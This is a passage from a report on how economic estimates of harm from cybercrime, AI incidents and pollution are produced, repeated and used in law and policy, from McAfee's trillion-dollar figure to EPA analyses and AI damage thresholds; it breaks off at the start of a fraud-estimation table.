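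It is also hard to trace incidents to their cause. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, often because a report names the platform that carried a scam but not the tool that made it. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, and his colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents by type and severity, but they haven't yet fully validated it. Mylius is also working on adapting methods from disease surveillance, where health agencies have long had to estimate total illness from the cases that doctors report. New laws in the European Union and California require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones, so they will help more with rare disasters than with everyday fraud.

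### Adding up what exists

Someone who wanted a single total for AI in 2026 could add the FBI's $893 million, the $3.7 billion of damage from data-centre pollution that Muller provisionally attributed to AI, and the $54–70 billion that AI adds to the cost of disinformation if Sopra Steria's percentages apply to its whole total. The sum is $59–75 billion.

More than 90 per cent of the sum comes from Sopra Steria's total, so it shares that total's problems. Sopra Steria also counts AI-enabled fraud worldwide, so adding the FBI's complaints probably counts some of the same thefts twice. The three figures cover different years and places. Two use different baselines, and the FBI's has none. Including a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of the $550 trillion event would add $55 billion and nearly double the sum, with no new evidence about AI.

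## Who commissions the figures and how they change as they are repeated

The $1 trillion harm total that McAfee announced in 2009 has the best-documented history, because Maass and Rajagopalan later interviewed many of the people involved. McAfee's own staff projected the figure, and within four months of the announcement the US president cited it in a speech.

### McAfee's trillion

McAfee decided in 2008 to commission a report on how the economic downturn was affecting data theft, and put a public relations official, Sal Viveros, in charge. A marketing company surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world. Researchers at Purdue University, led by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, analysed the answers and helped write the report. McAfee helped direct $30,000 from a foundation to Purdue for the work.

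The company released the report in Davos on 29 January 2009. The 31-page report gives an average loss of $4.6 million of intellectual property per company, but no worldwide total. The $1 trillion figure appeared only in the press release. It was extrapolated from the respondents' combined loss of $4.6 billion and is more than 200 times as large. To reach it, about 217,000 companies would have to lose as much as the average respondent. Viveros said in 2012 that technology, marketing and sales staff had done the calculation, but he didn't say how many companies they used.

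Several people who had worked on the report objected. Spafford was "really kind of appalled" by the size of the number. His colleague Jackie Rees Ulmer saw a draft of the release a few days early and raised concerns. She was almost certain she had called the number unsupportable. Viveros said nobody at Purdue had told McAfee that. Ross Anderson, who later led the 2012 cybercrime study, was on the report's list of contributors but knew nothing of the trillion-dollar figure before McAfee announced it. He described the figure's intellectual quality as "below abysmal".

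The contributors' names still made the figure more credible. On 29 May 2009, President Obama said in his first major speech on cybersecurity that criminals had stolen intellectual property worth "up to $1 trillion" the year before. The policy review he was presenting cited McAfee's press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, had been comfortable with the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue. After the speech, she made inquiries, found no proven method behind the figure and largely stopped using it.

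Other officials kept using the $1 trillion estimate. In July 2012, General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), quoted it while urging Congress to pass cybersecurity legislation. He also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, the main sponsors of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, cited both numbers. Alexander called the losses "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Taken literally, that would mean most of the money went to someone else and was not lost to the world.

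He credited the $250 billion figure to the security company Symantec, which had repeated it from another source. Maass and Rajagopalan traced it to a 2003 speech by the FBI director. An FBI spokeswoman pointed them to a Justice Department document that cited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed them to a US Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

The NSA's press office, when sent several critiques of the numbers, replied that the information was "appropriately sourced". Lieberman's spokeswoman said the senator considered McAfee, Symantec and General Alexander reputable. But Alexander had taken his numbers from the two companies, so his endorsement added no evidence.

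### What McAfee paid for next

McAfee then turned to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, for what Bloomberg described as a more accurate projection. In July 2013, CSIS (2013) announced a global range of $100–500 billion, the top of which was half McAfee's earlier figure. The researchers distrusted surveys because companies often can't tell what thieves took, and those that choose to answer may not be typical. They built their model partly on comparisons with car crashes, piracy, petty theft and the drug trade. Such comparisons can show whether an estimate is plausible, but they don't measure cybercrime.

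Press reports disagreed about the study's range almost immediately. The Washington Times (2013) gave it as $300–400 billion, and PropertyCasualty360 (2013) as $300 billion to $1 trillion. PropertyCasualty360 also described the study's $100 billion estimate for the United States as far lower than McAfee's $1 trillion, although McAfee's figure was global. CSIS announced that cybercrime might have led to the loss of as many as 508,000 American jobs. James Lewis, a co-author, called this a high-end estimate of jobs "potentially lost", but the announcement's headline described the study as the first to connect cybercrime to job loss.

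The total then rose with each new report that McAfee sponsored. The 2014 edition put the median global cost of cybercrime at $445 billion (eWeek, *CSIS Study Pegs Median Global Cyber-Crime Cost at $445 Billion*). Lewis's *Economic Impact of Cybercrime* summarises the 2018 edition. By December 2020, McAfee was again announcing a cost of more than $1 trillion.

| Report | Total announced | Average shown in the 2020 report |
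|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $100–500 billion | $300 billion |
| 2014 | $375–575 billion, median $445 billion | $475 billion |
| 2018 | close to $600 billion | $522.5 billion |
| 2020 | more than $1 trillion | $945 billion |

In *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, Malekos Smith and Lostri reached the 2020 total by adding $145 billion of security spending to $945 billion of losses. They used the model from the earlier reports, and the 2013 study listed the cost of securing networks among its losses, so they may have counted some defence costs twice.

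Their chart also puts the 2018 average at $522.5 billion, while their text says cybercrime cost more than $600 billion. The average is exactly halfway between $445 billion and $600 billion, so $600 billion was probably the top of a range. Losses rose by 58 per cent in two years if measured from $600 billion, and by 81 per cent if measured from the average.

### An interest is not an error

McAfee sold security products in both 2009 and 2013, yet the later study it sponsored produced a much lower figure. Since the company had a financial interest both times, the difference can be explained by the change of method but not by that interest. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to check a figure, but finding out whether the figure is wrong requires examining the data and the calculation.

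Most people who publish large harm figures gain something from them. Security companies sell more when customers feel threatened, and Symantec told readers of its cybercrime report: "Don't get angry. Get Norton." CHEQ and Deloitte also sell services to counter the harms whose costs they estimated. Campaign groups use large totals to attract donors, and agencies use them to argue for budgets and powers. Journalists need a number that fits in a headline. Bloomberg and the technology site CNET both reported McAfee's trillion-dollar figure without scepticism.

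Others benefit from low estimates. A company that has been careless with its customers' data may hide an attack to keep their trust, which lowers any total based on reported losses. Manufacturers also benefit from low estimates of the harm their products do. AI developers, however, benefit when estimates of the time their products save are high.

The tobacco company Philip Morris went further with a 2001 study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which found that smoking had improved the Czech government's finances by about $147 million in 1999. The study counted as gains both cigarette taxes, which are a transfer from smokers, and the money the state saved on pensions and care when smokers died early. This might have been a fair calculation of the effect on the government's budget, but it would be absurd as an estimate of social cost because it gives no value to the lost years of life.

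A source with a stake in the figure can also be roughly right. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates and put the annual total at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent chance that it lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. McAfee's 2020 figure is just above the top of that range, and it includes stolen intellectual property, which their estimate leaves out. This doesn't vindicate the 2009 figure, because that figure described an earlier year and a bad method can produce a nearly correct number by luck.

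GovAI's researchers have an interest too, since a large baseline makes AI-enabled cybercrime look more important. By their estimate, a 20 per cent increase over the baseline would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach a level of damage at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards. But they publish their inputs, so readers can check them for weaknesses.

For businesses, the paper starts from a British survey that recorded only each victim's most disruptive incident. It multiplies the cost of that incident by three to account for the victim's other incidents that year, and calls this multiplier a subjective judgement. The result is about $176 billion worldwide, which the paper rounds to $200 billion. Counting only the worst incident would give $59 billion, while assuming that all of the roughly 20 attacks a year were equally bad would give $1.2 trillion. The paper says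 the true figure is probably closer to the low end, because one incident probably causes most of a victim's losses.

The public can end up with inflated numbers even if every estimator is honest. Suppose five teams estimate the same harm at $50 billion, $100 billion, $200 billion, $400 billion and $1 trillion. If newspapers report only the largest estimate, readers will see a figure five times the middle one.

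### Why bad numbers last

The policy analyst Max Singer described the problem in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1971). Officials in New York City were claiming that heroin addicts stole $2–5 billion of property a year. The usual calculation assumed that 100,000 addicts each needed $30 a day, or about $1.1 billion a year in total, and sold stolen goods for a quarter of their value.

Singer started from the victims instead. If thieves broke into one in five of the city's 2.5 million homes every year and took $200 each time, they would get $100 million a year. Even with generous allowances for shoplifting and street robbery, he struggled to reach $500 million, and he thought $250 million more likely. This check would have taken anyone a few minutes, but the officials repeating the number hadn't done it. Within days of McAfee's announcement, the security consultant Amrit Williams did a similar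 check by comparing the trillion dollars with a US economy of about $14 trillion.

In *The (Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984), Peter Reuter, an economist who studies illegal markets, found that official drug statistics were still badly inflated. He argued that many people had an interest in keeping them high and nobody had an interest in making them accurate. He also thought that such numbers survive because few decisions depend on them. For example, a speech calling for better computer security is about as persuasive whether it cites losses of $300 billion or $1 trillion, so the speaker has little reason to check the figure.

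*Sex, Drugs, and Body Counts* (2010), a collection edited by the political scientists Peter Andreas and Kelly Greenhill, adds that it is hard to draw attention to a problem without a number. Once a number is established, lowering it can look like an insult to the victims. For years, politicians and journalists said the war in Bosnia had killed 200,000 people or more. Researchers in Sarajevo then listed the dead by name and counted just under 100,000, and some Bosnians accused them of belittling the crimes. The same pressures can keep a number too low, for example when a government at war plays down civilian deaths.

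### What drops off on the way

Figures usually lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In 2018, the research organisation RAND published three models of global cyber risk, with total costs of $0.8 trillion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, people often cite these as estimates of what cybercrime costs. The first two models estimate what would be lost if every attack succeeded, without accounting for the probability of an attack, and the second counts all assets as vulnerable, including cornfields. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applies it to whole industries. If its $22.5 trillion were an annual cost, it would equal about 22 per cent of world output.

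Forecasts come to be treated as measurements in much the same way. *Why we need global rules to crack down on cybercrime* (Muggah and Margolis, 2023) cites an industry group's figures for cybercrime costs of $6 trillion for 2021 and $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. *WEF Highlights Urgency For Global Rules to Fight Cybercrime* (Alaniz Salazar, 2023) identifies the group as the research company Cybersecurity Ventures. The increase is almost exactly 15 per cent a year for four years, which suggests that someone chose a growth rate instead of collecting new data.

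The Open University's course page *The Economic and Societal Impact of Cybercrime* describes the $6 trillion as "the current annual cost of cybercrime", though it also includes a forecast of $10.5 trillion by the end of 2025. The figure is followed by a question about what the world could buy with the money "instead of handing it over to hackers and criminals". But most definitions behind totals of this size include lost productivity and damaged reputations, which are not money that criminals receive or that anyone could spend on ending hunger.

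### From an infographic to the Federal Reserve

In April 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cited estimates that cyber incidents cost between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, once indirect costs are included. World output is about $110 trillion, so the range is $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion a year. In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Barr (2025) gave the whole range, but a listener could easily remember only the 10 per cent.

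His footnote cites a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* and gives its date as October 2024. The same range appears in the April 2024 edition, where Barbosa, Chen and colleagues attribute it to CSIS and the data company Statista. The 1 per cent matches the 2020 estimate that McAfee sponsored. For the other end of the range, their reference list gives the web address of a Statista infographic titled "Cybercrime Expected to Skyrocket in Coming Years".

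Protothema's *Cybercrime Expected To Skyrocket in Coming Years (infographic)* (2022) reproduces the accompanying text, which puts the cost of cybercrime at $8.44 trillion in 2022 and $23.84 trillion by 2027. Barbosa and colleagues don't explain how they got from these figures to 10 per cent. The 2022 figure was about 8 per cent of world output that year, which they may have rounded up, and the 2027 forecast would be closer to 20 per cent.

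Statista has since cut its estimates. A later version of its *Cybercrime Expected To Skyrocket in Coming Years* forecasts $13.82 trillion by 2028. The matching series in Wanyoike (2025), *Estimated annual cost of cybercrime worldwide ($ trillion)*, has $12.43 trillion for 2027, about half the original forecast. It also lowers the 2022 figure from $8.44 trillion to $7.08 trillion, although 2022 was nearly over when the first infographic came out.

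Barr's footnote also cites the article by Muggah and Margolis, but the article may not be independent support. Its figures come from Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes *Cybercrime Magazine*, and Statista took its definition of cybercrime from that magazine.

Statista's forecast was attributed to the IMF even before the IMF cited it. In October 2023, Anne Neuberger, a US deputy national security adviser, told reporters that cybercrime would cost more than $23 trillion in 2027, up from $8.4 trillion in 2022, "according to FBI and IMF data". The U.S. Department of State published the transcript, and ABS-CBN News repeated the attribution. The numbers match Statista's, and Neuberger may have named the two agencies because Statista had credited them for some of its inputs. Anyone who checked her claim against the IMF chapter six months later would have found apparent confirmation, but the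 chapter's figures came from the same infographic.

According to the IMF chapter, companies worldwide had also reported almost $28 billion of direct losses from cyber incidents since 2020, or roughly $7 billion a year. These reports are certainly incomplete, and they exclude indirect costs such as lost customers. But for total losses to reach 10 per cent of world output, the missing losses would have to be more than a thousand times the reported ones.

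### The $67.4 billion for AI hallucinations

Many business websites state that AI hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact, cost companies $67.4 billion in 2024. The sites credit different sources for this figure. Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, attributed it to "recent comprehensive studies" but cited only the website AllAboutAI. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credited "Nova Spivack's research". The marketing company Four Dots listed AllAboutAI as its source, and Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credited research compiled by Four Dots. All four trace back to AllAboutAI, but a reader could easily mistake them for separate studies that agree.

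Descriptions of the figure also became more confident. PodSlice's *AI Hallucinations Cost $67.4 Billion Last Year* calls it "actual documented damage" and denies that it is a projection. ViviScape adds that the cost would rise 66 per cent to $112 billion in 2025.

ViviScape also states that the average business user spends 4.3 hours a week checking AI output, at a cost of about $14,200 a year. At that rate, $67.4 billion would cover fewer than five million users. Far more people use AI at work, so either the total leaves out checking time or at least one of the numbers is wrong.

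The $67.4 billion figure can be traced only as far as AllAboutAI. None of the passages that repeat it identifies the businesses that lost money or explains how anyone established that AI errors caused the losses. Four Dots prints the figure under the heading "The Business Cost Nobody Is Tracking" and says that most organisations using AI have no structured way to measure what its errors cost them. If that is true, it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated a worldwide total to the nearest $100 million.

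## What the figures have done in law and policy

Senators cited McAfee's $1 trillion estimate in support of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, but the Senate didn't pass the bill. How often politicians repeat a figure is therefore poor evidence of its influence. A figure influences a decision if a different number could have led to a different choice. It has no effect if officials have already chosen or the law forbids them to consider money. Some of the best-documented cases of both kinds come from the EPA, which has estimated the dollar value of its rules' effects for more than 40 years.

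### Lead in petrol

Refiners added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. In 1984 they could put 1.10 grams in each gallon of leaded petrol, and the EPA had to decide whether to lower that limit, how far and how fast. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, compared the extra cost of refining with the benefits of a limit of 0.10 grams. Their estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars, were:

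| Item | 1986 |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | $5.9 billion |
| Less car maintenance | $0.9 billion |
| Children's medical care and schooling | $0.6 billion |
| Less of other pollutants | $0.2 billion |
| Better fuel economy | $0.2 billion |
| **Total benefits** | **$7.8 billion** |
| Extra refining cost | $0.6 billion |

Lead fouls spark plugs and corrodes exhausts, which explains the saving on maintenance. It also ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas, but many drivers put leaded petrol in cars with converters because it was cheaper. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) names this fuel switching as a major reason for the decision.

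Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure. The evidence for that link was new, and the EPA was still asking for comments on it when it announced the rule in March 1985. Even without the blood pressure benefits, the benefits exceeded the costs by $1.3 billion. Savings on maintenance and fuel alone came to $1.1 billion, enough to exceed the costs without counting any health benefits.

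The main argument for keeping some lead was that it protected the valve seats of older engines, including those in farm machinery. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), the EPA concluded from three vehicle studies that such engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon. A limit of 0.10 grams left a margin above that range, and the agency put off deciding on a total ban.

The order of events suggests that the analysis influenced the decision. The economists had finished a draft by March 1984, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, proposed the lower limit that July. In a later review of 15 such analyses, the EPA credited this one with the largest gain in net benefits, $6.7 billion. The EPA calculated that the 15 analyses cost about $10 million in total and returned 1,000 times as much. That ratio is too high because it assumes that nobody would have improved the rules without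 the economists, and doctors were already pressing for less lead in petrol. The analysis probably made the cut faster and deeper, but nobody can say by how much.

### Large totals with no decision attached

The EPA's most famous total is much larger but probably had much less effect on law and policy. In 1990 Congress ordered the agency to assess the costs and benefits of the Clean Air Act since 1970. The EPA's 1997 report compared actual pollution from 1970 to 1990 with a scenario in which the economy grew but pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970. Its central estimate of the benefits was $22.2 trillion in 1990 dollars, with a range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion, against costs of about $0.5 trillion.

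Some economists objected to the baseline because states and cities had begun to control smoke before 1970, and as people grew richer they would probably have demanded cleaner air even without a federal law. If half of the improvement would have happened anyway, the central estimate falls to $11.1 trillion. The benefits would very likely still exceed the costs. Even if the Act was responsible for all of the costs, it would have paid for itself by causing about one-fortieth of the improvement, or about a tenth at the bottom of the range.

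However, no decision depended on that result. The report covered years that had already passed, and Congress had strengthened the Act in 1990 without waiting for it. An average return of 40 to 1 over two decades also doesn't mean the next rule is worth its cost, because the cheapest and most useful controls usually come first.

In 2024 the EPA cut the limit for fine particles in outdoor air from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. Its announcement opened with estimates that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. But the Clean Air Act doesn't allow the agency to consider costs when it sets this limit, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. The agency could use the $46 billion estimate to help persuade the public, but not as a lawful reason for choosing 9. The estimate also played no visible part when the limit was challenged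 in court. King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, reports that an appeals court upheld the limit in June 2026 after rejecting arguments about the agency's powers and its attention to environmental justice.

### The price of carbon under three presidents

The social cost of carbon entered American rule-making because of a lawsuit. Regulators had set fuel-economy standards without putting any value on lower carbon emissions, arguing that published estimates varied too widely. In 2008 a federal court ruled that the value was uncertain but clearly wasn't zero, and the EPA then began to price carbon in its analyses. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes what followed. The values for 2010, 2021 and 2023 are for a tonne emitted in 2030.

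| Year | President | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | $50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5 per cent | Worldwide |
| 2019 | Trump | $1–8 (2016 dollars) | 7 to 3 per cent | United States |
| 2021 | Biden | $89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5 per cent | Worldwide |
| 2023 | Biden | $140–380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5 to 1.5 per cent | Worldwide |
| 2025 | Trump | None | – | – |

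The 2019 values came from much the same models as the Obama administration's. They were lower because officials counted only damage inside the United States and discounted the future more heavily. Between 2021 and 2023, newer research raised the value at a 2.5 per cent discount rate from $89 to $140, and lower discount rates extended the range to $380.

Agencies used these values in rules on cars, power stations and household appliances, and in decisions on oil and gas leases, but it is less clear whether the values changed those decisions. In a 2015 paper, Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined the major federal regulations issued since 2008 and found that pricing carbon seldom affected whether the chosen policy looked better than doing nothing. For most of the rules, other benefits such as fuel savings already exceeded the costs. The low values of 2019 may have mattered more because they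 helped officials defend the repeal of earlier climate rules, although the administration wanted those repeals before it had the values.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained the estimates. The White House's acting regulatory chief then told agencies that the occasions for pricing greenhouse gases would be "few to none" (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). He said that if a court requires an agency to count its emissions, the agency should report tonnes, not dollars. He argued that dollar values would mislead the public and cause officials to weigh "highly uncertain dollar figures against more concrete costs". Some of the uncertainties he lists are real, such as the discount rate and future economic growth, but he also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate, which scientists settled long ago.

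Federal agencies still have no common price for carbon, and few rules remain where they could use one. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule* reports that the agency repealed the standards for power plants in September.

### Taking the price off clean air

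The EPA has now applied the same argument to fine particles, whose effects on health are much better established than the cost of a tonne of carbon. In January 2026 it issued a rule for new gas turbines, the kind that power stations and some data centres use. In the economic analysis for that rule, the EPA (2026) announced that it would keep estimating emissions but would stop putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling". It gave three main reasons:

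- Single estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision".
- Analysts often multiplied emissions by a national average value per ton, although the harm depends on the weather and on who lives downwind.
- The air is now so much cleaner that many of the claimed benefits occur below the national limit, where the effects are less certain.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, disputes the arguments about false precision and cleaner air. It notes that the agency has published ranges and sensitivity analyses for decades, with the approval of several scientific panels. It adds that the national limit is a policy choice and that studies have found no level below which particles are harmless. The EPA is right that a national average value per ton is crude, but the remedy is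 to model where the pollution goes, as Muller did.

The economists' best argument is that the EPA still puts a dollar value on costs, which are also uncertain, and includes only one short paragraph on how far those estimates might be wrong. ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026) reports the agency's reply to its critics that declining to price health effects is not the same as ignoring them. That reply would be more convincing if the agency had reported the expected deaths and illnesses without dollar values, but it reported only tons of pollution.

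One part of the turbine rule relaxes the limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles, for large efficient turbines that run less than 45 per cent of the time. In the EPA's lower scenario, each year's batch of these turbines costs $3.9 million more to build than less efficient ones and saves $14.3 million in fuel over 30 years, a net saving of $10.4 million. The batch also emits an extra 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The agency counted the fuel savings for all 30 years but listed the extra pollution only up to 2032.

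At the same discount rate of 3 per cent, 30 years of that pollution would cancel the saving if each ton did about $11,000 of harm. The estimate by Qiang and colleagues for the Colossus 2 turbines works out at about $23,000 a ton if nitrogen oxides caused all the damage. Those turbines are close to a large city, so a typical ton probably does less harm. The rule also tightens limits on other turbines, so overall it should slightly reduce emissions by 2032. An official could decide whether to relax this limit by judging whether the harm per ton is above or below $11,000, without knowing the precise value.

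Some pollution limits cost more than their estimated benefits even when health is given a dollar value. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power stations. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* gives the agency's 2024 estimates as $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, against $860 million in costs. Because those benefits were only half the costs, defenders of the limits had to rely on the harm from mercury itself, which the agency had never managed to price.

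The EPA's fact sheet on that repeal promised that Americans would save $670 million through cheaper heating, transport and utilities. But E&E News reported that the agency's own staff expected no effect on retail electricity prices, which suggests that power companies will keep most of the money.

For the largest repeals, the effects that officials leave out determine whether the estimate shows a gain or a loss. The EPA estimated that ending the vehicle standards would make Americans better off by as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a 2026 series of articles from Resources for the Future, estimates a loss of at least $700 billion for cars and other light vehicles. The EPA had left out damage to the climate and to local air. It had also counted only the first two and a half years of the fuel savings that buyers would lose, based on an uncertain guess that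 drivers dislike fuel-saving technology.

In a later article in the series, Resources for the Future estimated that the repeals for vehicles and power stations, together with a planned weakening of other vehicle limits, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. It valued the health damage at about $780 billion. These estimates come from one institute's models and depend on how fast electricity demand grows. For the power station repeal alone, though, the health damage is more than double the savings the EPA claimed, so a moderate error wouldn't change which is larger.

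The missing prices probably didn't cause the repeals, which the administration had promised in advance, but they may matter more in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the EPA had to consider costs before regulating mercury from power stations, but did not say how to weigh them against benefits. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that no enforceable rule requires a particular method, according to a summary of the interview by his law firm, Bracewell (2026). But judges can strike down a decision if an agency ignored an important part of the problem. Environmental groups and several states have challenged the mercury repeal partly on such grounds, according to The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). As of June 2026, the court handling that challenge had not received the main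 arguments.

### When a rough figure is better than none

Supporters and opponents of pricing are each right about some decisions. Supporters argue that officials in practice count an effect without a price as zero when they compare it with costs that have prices. Opponents reply that a spurious estimate is worse than none because it misdirects spending.

A rough figure is good enough for a yes-or-no choice if every plausible value gives the same answer. The petrol rule easily met that condition. For the turbines, the answer depends on the value per ton, but the official at least knows to investigate that number, and wouldn't if the analysis left the effect out.

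Rough figures do much more damage when someone uses them to divide a budget. A ministry that divided its cybercrime spending in proportion to Detica's totals would have put 62 per cent of it into protecting trade secrets and preventing espionage, on the basis of probabilities that Detica never published. A range around the total would not have prevented that mistake, because the error was in the shares. The ministry would do better to estimate what each extra pound would prevent, even if it could do so only for the crimes with good data.

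Officials who reject a number as too uncertain should apply the same standard to both sides of an analysis. An agency could consistently decline to put a dollar value on either fuel savings or deaths, but it would then have little left to analyse.

### A billion dollars of AI damage

Lawmakers and companies have begun to write dollar amounts into rules for AI. These amounts are thresholds that determine which risks a developer has to plan for.

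| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

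California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which it defines using the amounts in the table. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. OpenAI's framework is its own policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards.

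The amounts look like round numbers that someone chose rather than calculated. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million. The thresholds also imply different values per casualty, if the number of casualties and the dollar amount in each are treated as equally serious. The value is $20 million for the threshold of 50 casualties and $1 billion, $10 million for New York's version, and $100 million for OpenAI's, which uses 2,000 people and $200 billion. This imprecision does little harm, because a threshold only has to separate disasters from ordinary losses.

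Cases near the threshold are hard to judge. Under SB 53, the developer makes the assessment, usually before anything has happened. The law gives no method for calculating the damage and no baseline to measure it against. The test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, rather than what share of the harm is attributable to it, so a model that made a $2 billion attack slightly easier might be assigned all of the damage or none.

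The choice of which losses count could matter even more. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, one of the most expensive cyberattacks in British history, cost an estimated £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion), but much of that was lost production at the carmaker and its suppliers. If an AI system had carried out the same attack, a court might have to decide whether lost production is a "loss of property". If it isn't, the attack could fall below a $1 billion threshold. Stolen money presumably counts in full, even though economists would treat it as a transfer.

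Everyday fraud can't reach the threshold however large it grows, because it consists of many incidents. The FBI's $893 million of AI-related losses came from 22,364 complaints. OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude harm spread across many incidents, but it doesn't specify a period for counting losses. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that a 20 per cent rise in cybercrime would cost $100 billion a year. The total would reach "hundreds of billions" after two years, but it would count as severe harm only if OpenAI's staff added the years together.

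### Taxing AI for its external costs

A tax needs a more exact figure than a threshold does, at least if its purpose is to make polluters pay for the harm they cause. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list the main American proposals:

- Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-off tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund.
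- Senator Mark Kelly proposes a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, with contributions from technology companies.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.
- Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

As Faivre and Cen describe them, none of these proposals bases its rate on an estimate of damage. Several are mainly ways to share AI's profits, which doesn't require the rate to match the harm. Faivre and Cen favour carefully designed taxes and thank Warren's office for comments on the paper, but they set out the practical problems at length.

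Muller's figures show how hard it would be to set a corrective tax rate. Dividing his $24.6 billion by 251 million MWh gives $98 per MWh. With carbon at $50 a tonne the rate falls to $39, and with carbon unpriced, as in current federal policy, it falls to $18. These are also national averages, whereas a corrective tax should equal the harm from one more MWh in a particular place. Han and colleagues estimate that the same chip factory would do more than three times as much health damage in Ohio as in Arizona. The harm from water use also varies by place, since a gallon matters more in a desert. A uniform rate would therefore be too low in some places and too high in others.

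Meters record how much electricity a building uses but not how much of it is for AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's electricity should count if the results later help to train a model. One option they suggest is to tax all the data-centre electricity used by any firm that advertises AI. This would be easy to administer and might discourage firms from calling ordinary software AI, but it would also tax much computing unrelated to AI. If the aim is to reduce pollution, there is no need to separate AI from other computing, because a megawatt-hour from the same power station does the same damage whatever the servers are doing.

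A tax on electricity is harder to avoid than a tax on tokens or rented computing. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that companies use to meter AI services, would miss the electricity used to train models. A tax on rented computing would encourage large firms to build their own data centres. A tax on electricity covers both training and company-owned data centres, but companies can move to another state or country, and they may pass the cost on to small customers.

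Local disputes are mostly about electricity bills, and it is again uncertain how much of the increase data centres cause. Faivre and Cen cite a warning from the utility AEP Ohio that household bills would rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. It is therefore unclear how much of the $27 a tax on data centres should recover. Without estimating any damage, Ohio's regulators require large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that turn out to be unnecessary, but it does nothing about pollution.

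Faivre and Cen would leave some harms out of the tax system, including discrimination and the loss of privacy. A company that can pay a fixed amount for each violation may treat the payments as a normal business expense. They object to putting any price on these harms, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't resolve their objection.

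## Building an estimate of AI-assisted fraud, step by step

Suppose a government wants to know how much fraud against Americans is due to generative AI, meaning programs that write text, clone voices or make images on request. A workable version of the question is how much money people and businesses in the United States lost in 2025 to fraud that would have failed, or taken less, if criminals had not had generative AI. The baseline is the same country in the same year, except that criminals don't have generative AI. They still have phishing kits, older translation software and trafficked workers, and banks and victims keep every tool they had.

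On this definition, a scam that took $10,000 instead of $6,000 because of a cloned voice adds $4,000. The total is the product of four inputs:

**H = R × m × s × c**

H is the loss due to AI, R is the amount victims reported losing, and m is the under-reporting multiplier. s is the share of losses in which criminals used AI, and c is the fraction of those losses that AI caused. Multiplying s by c gives the share of losses attributable to AI.

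| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
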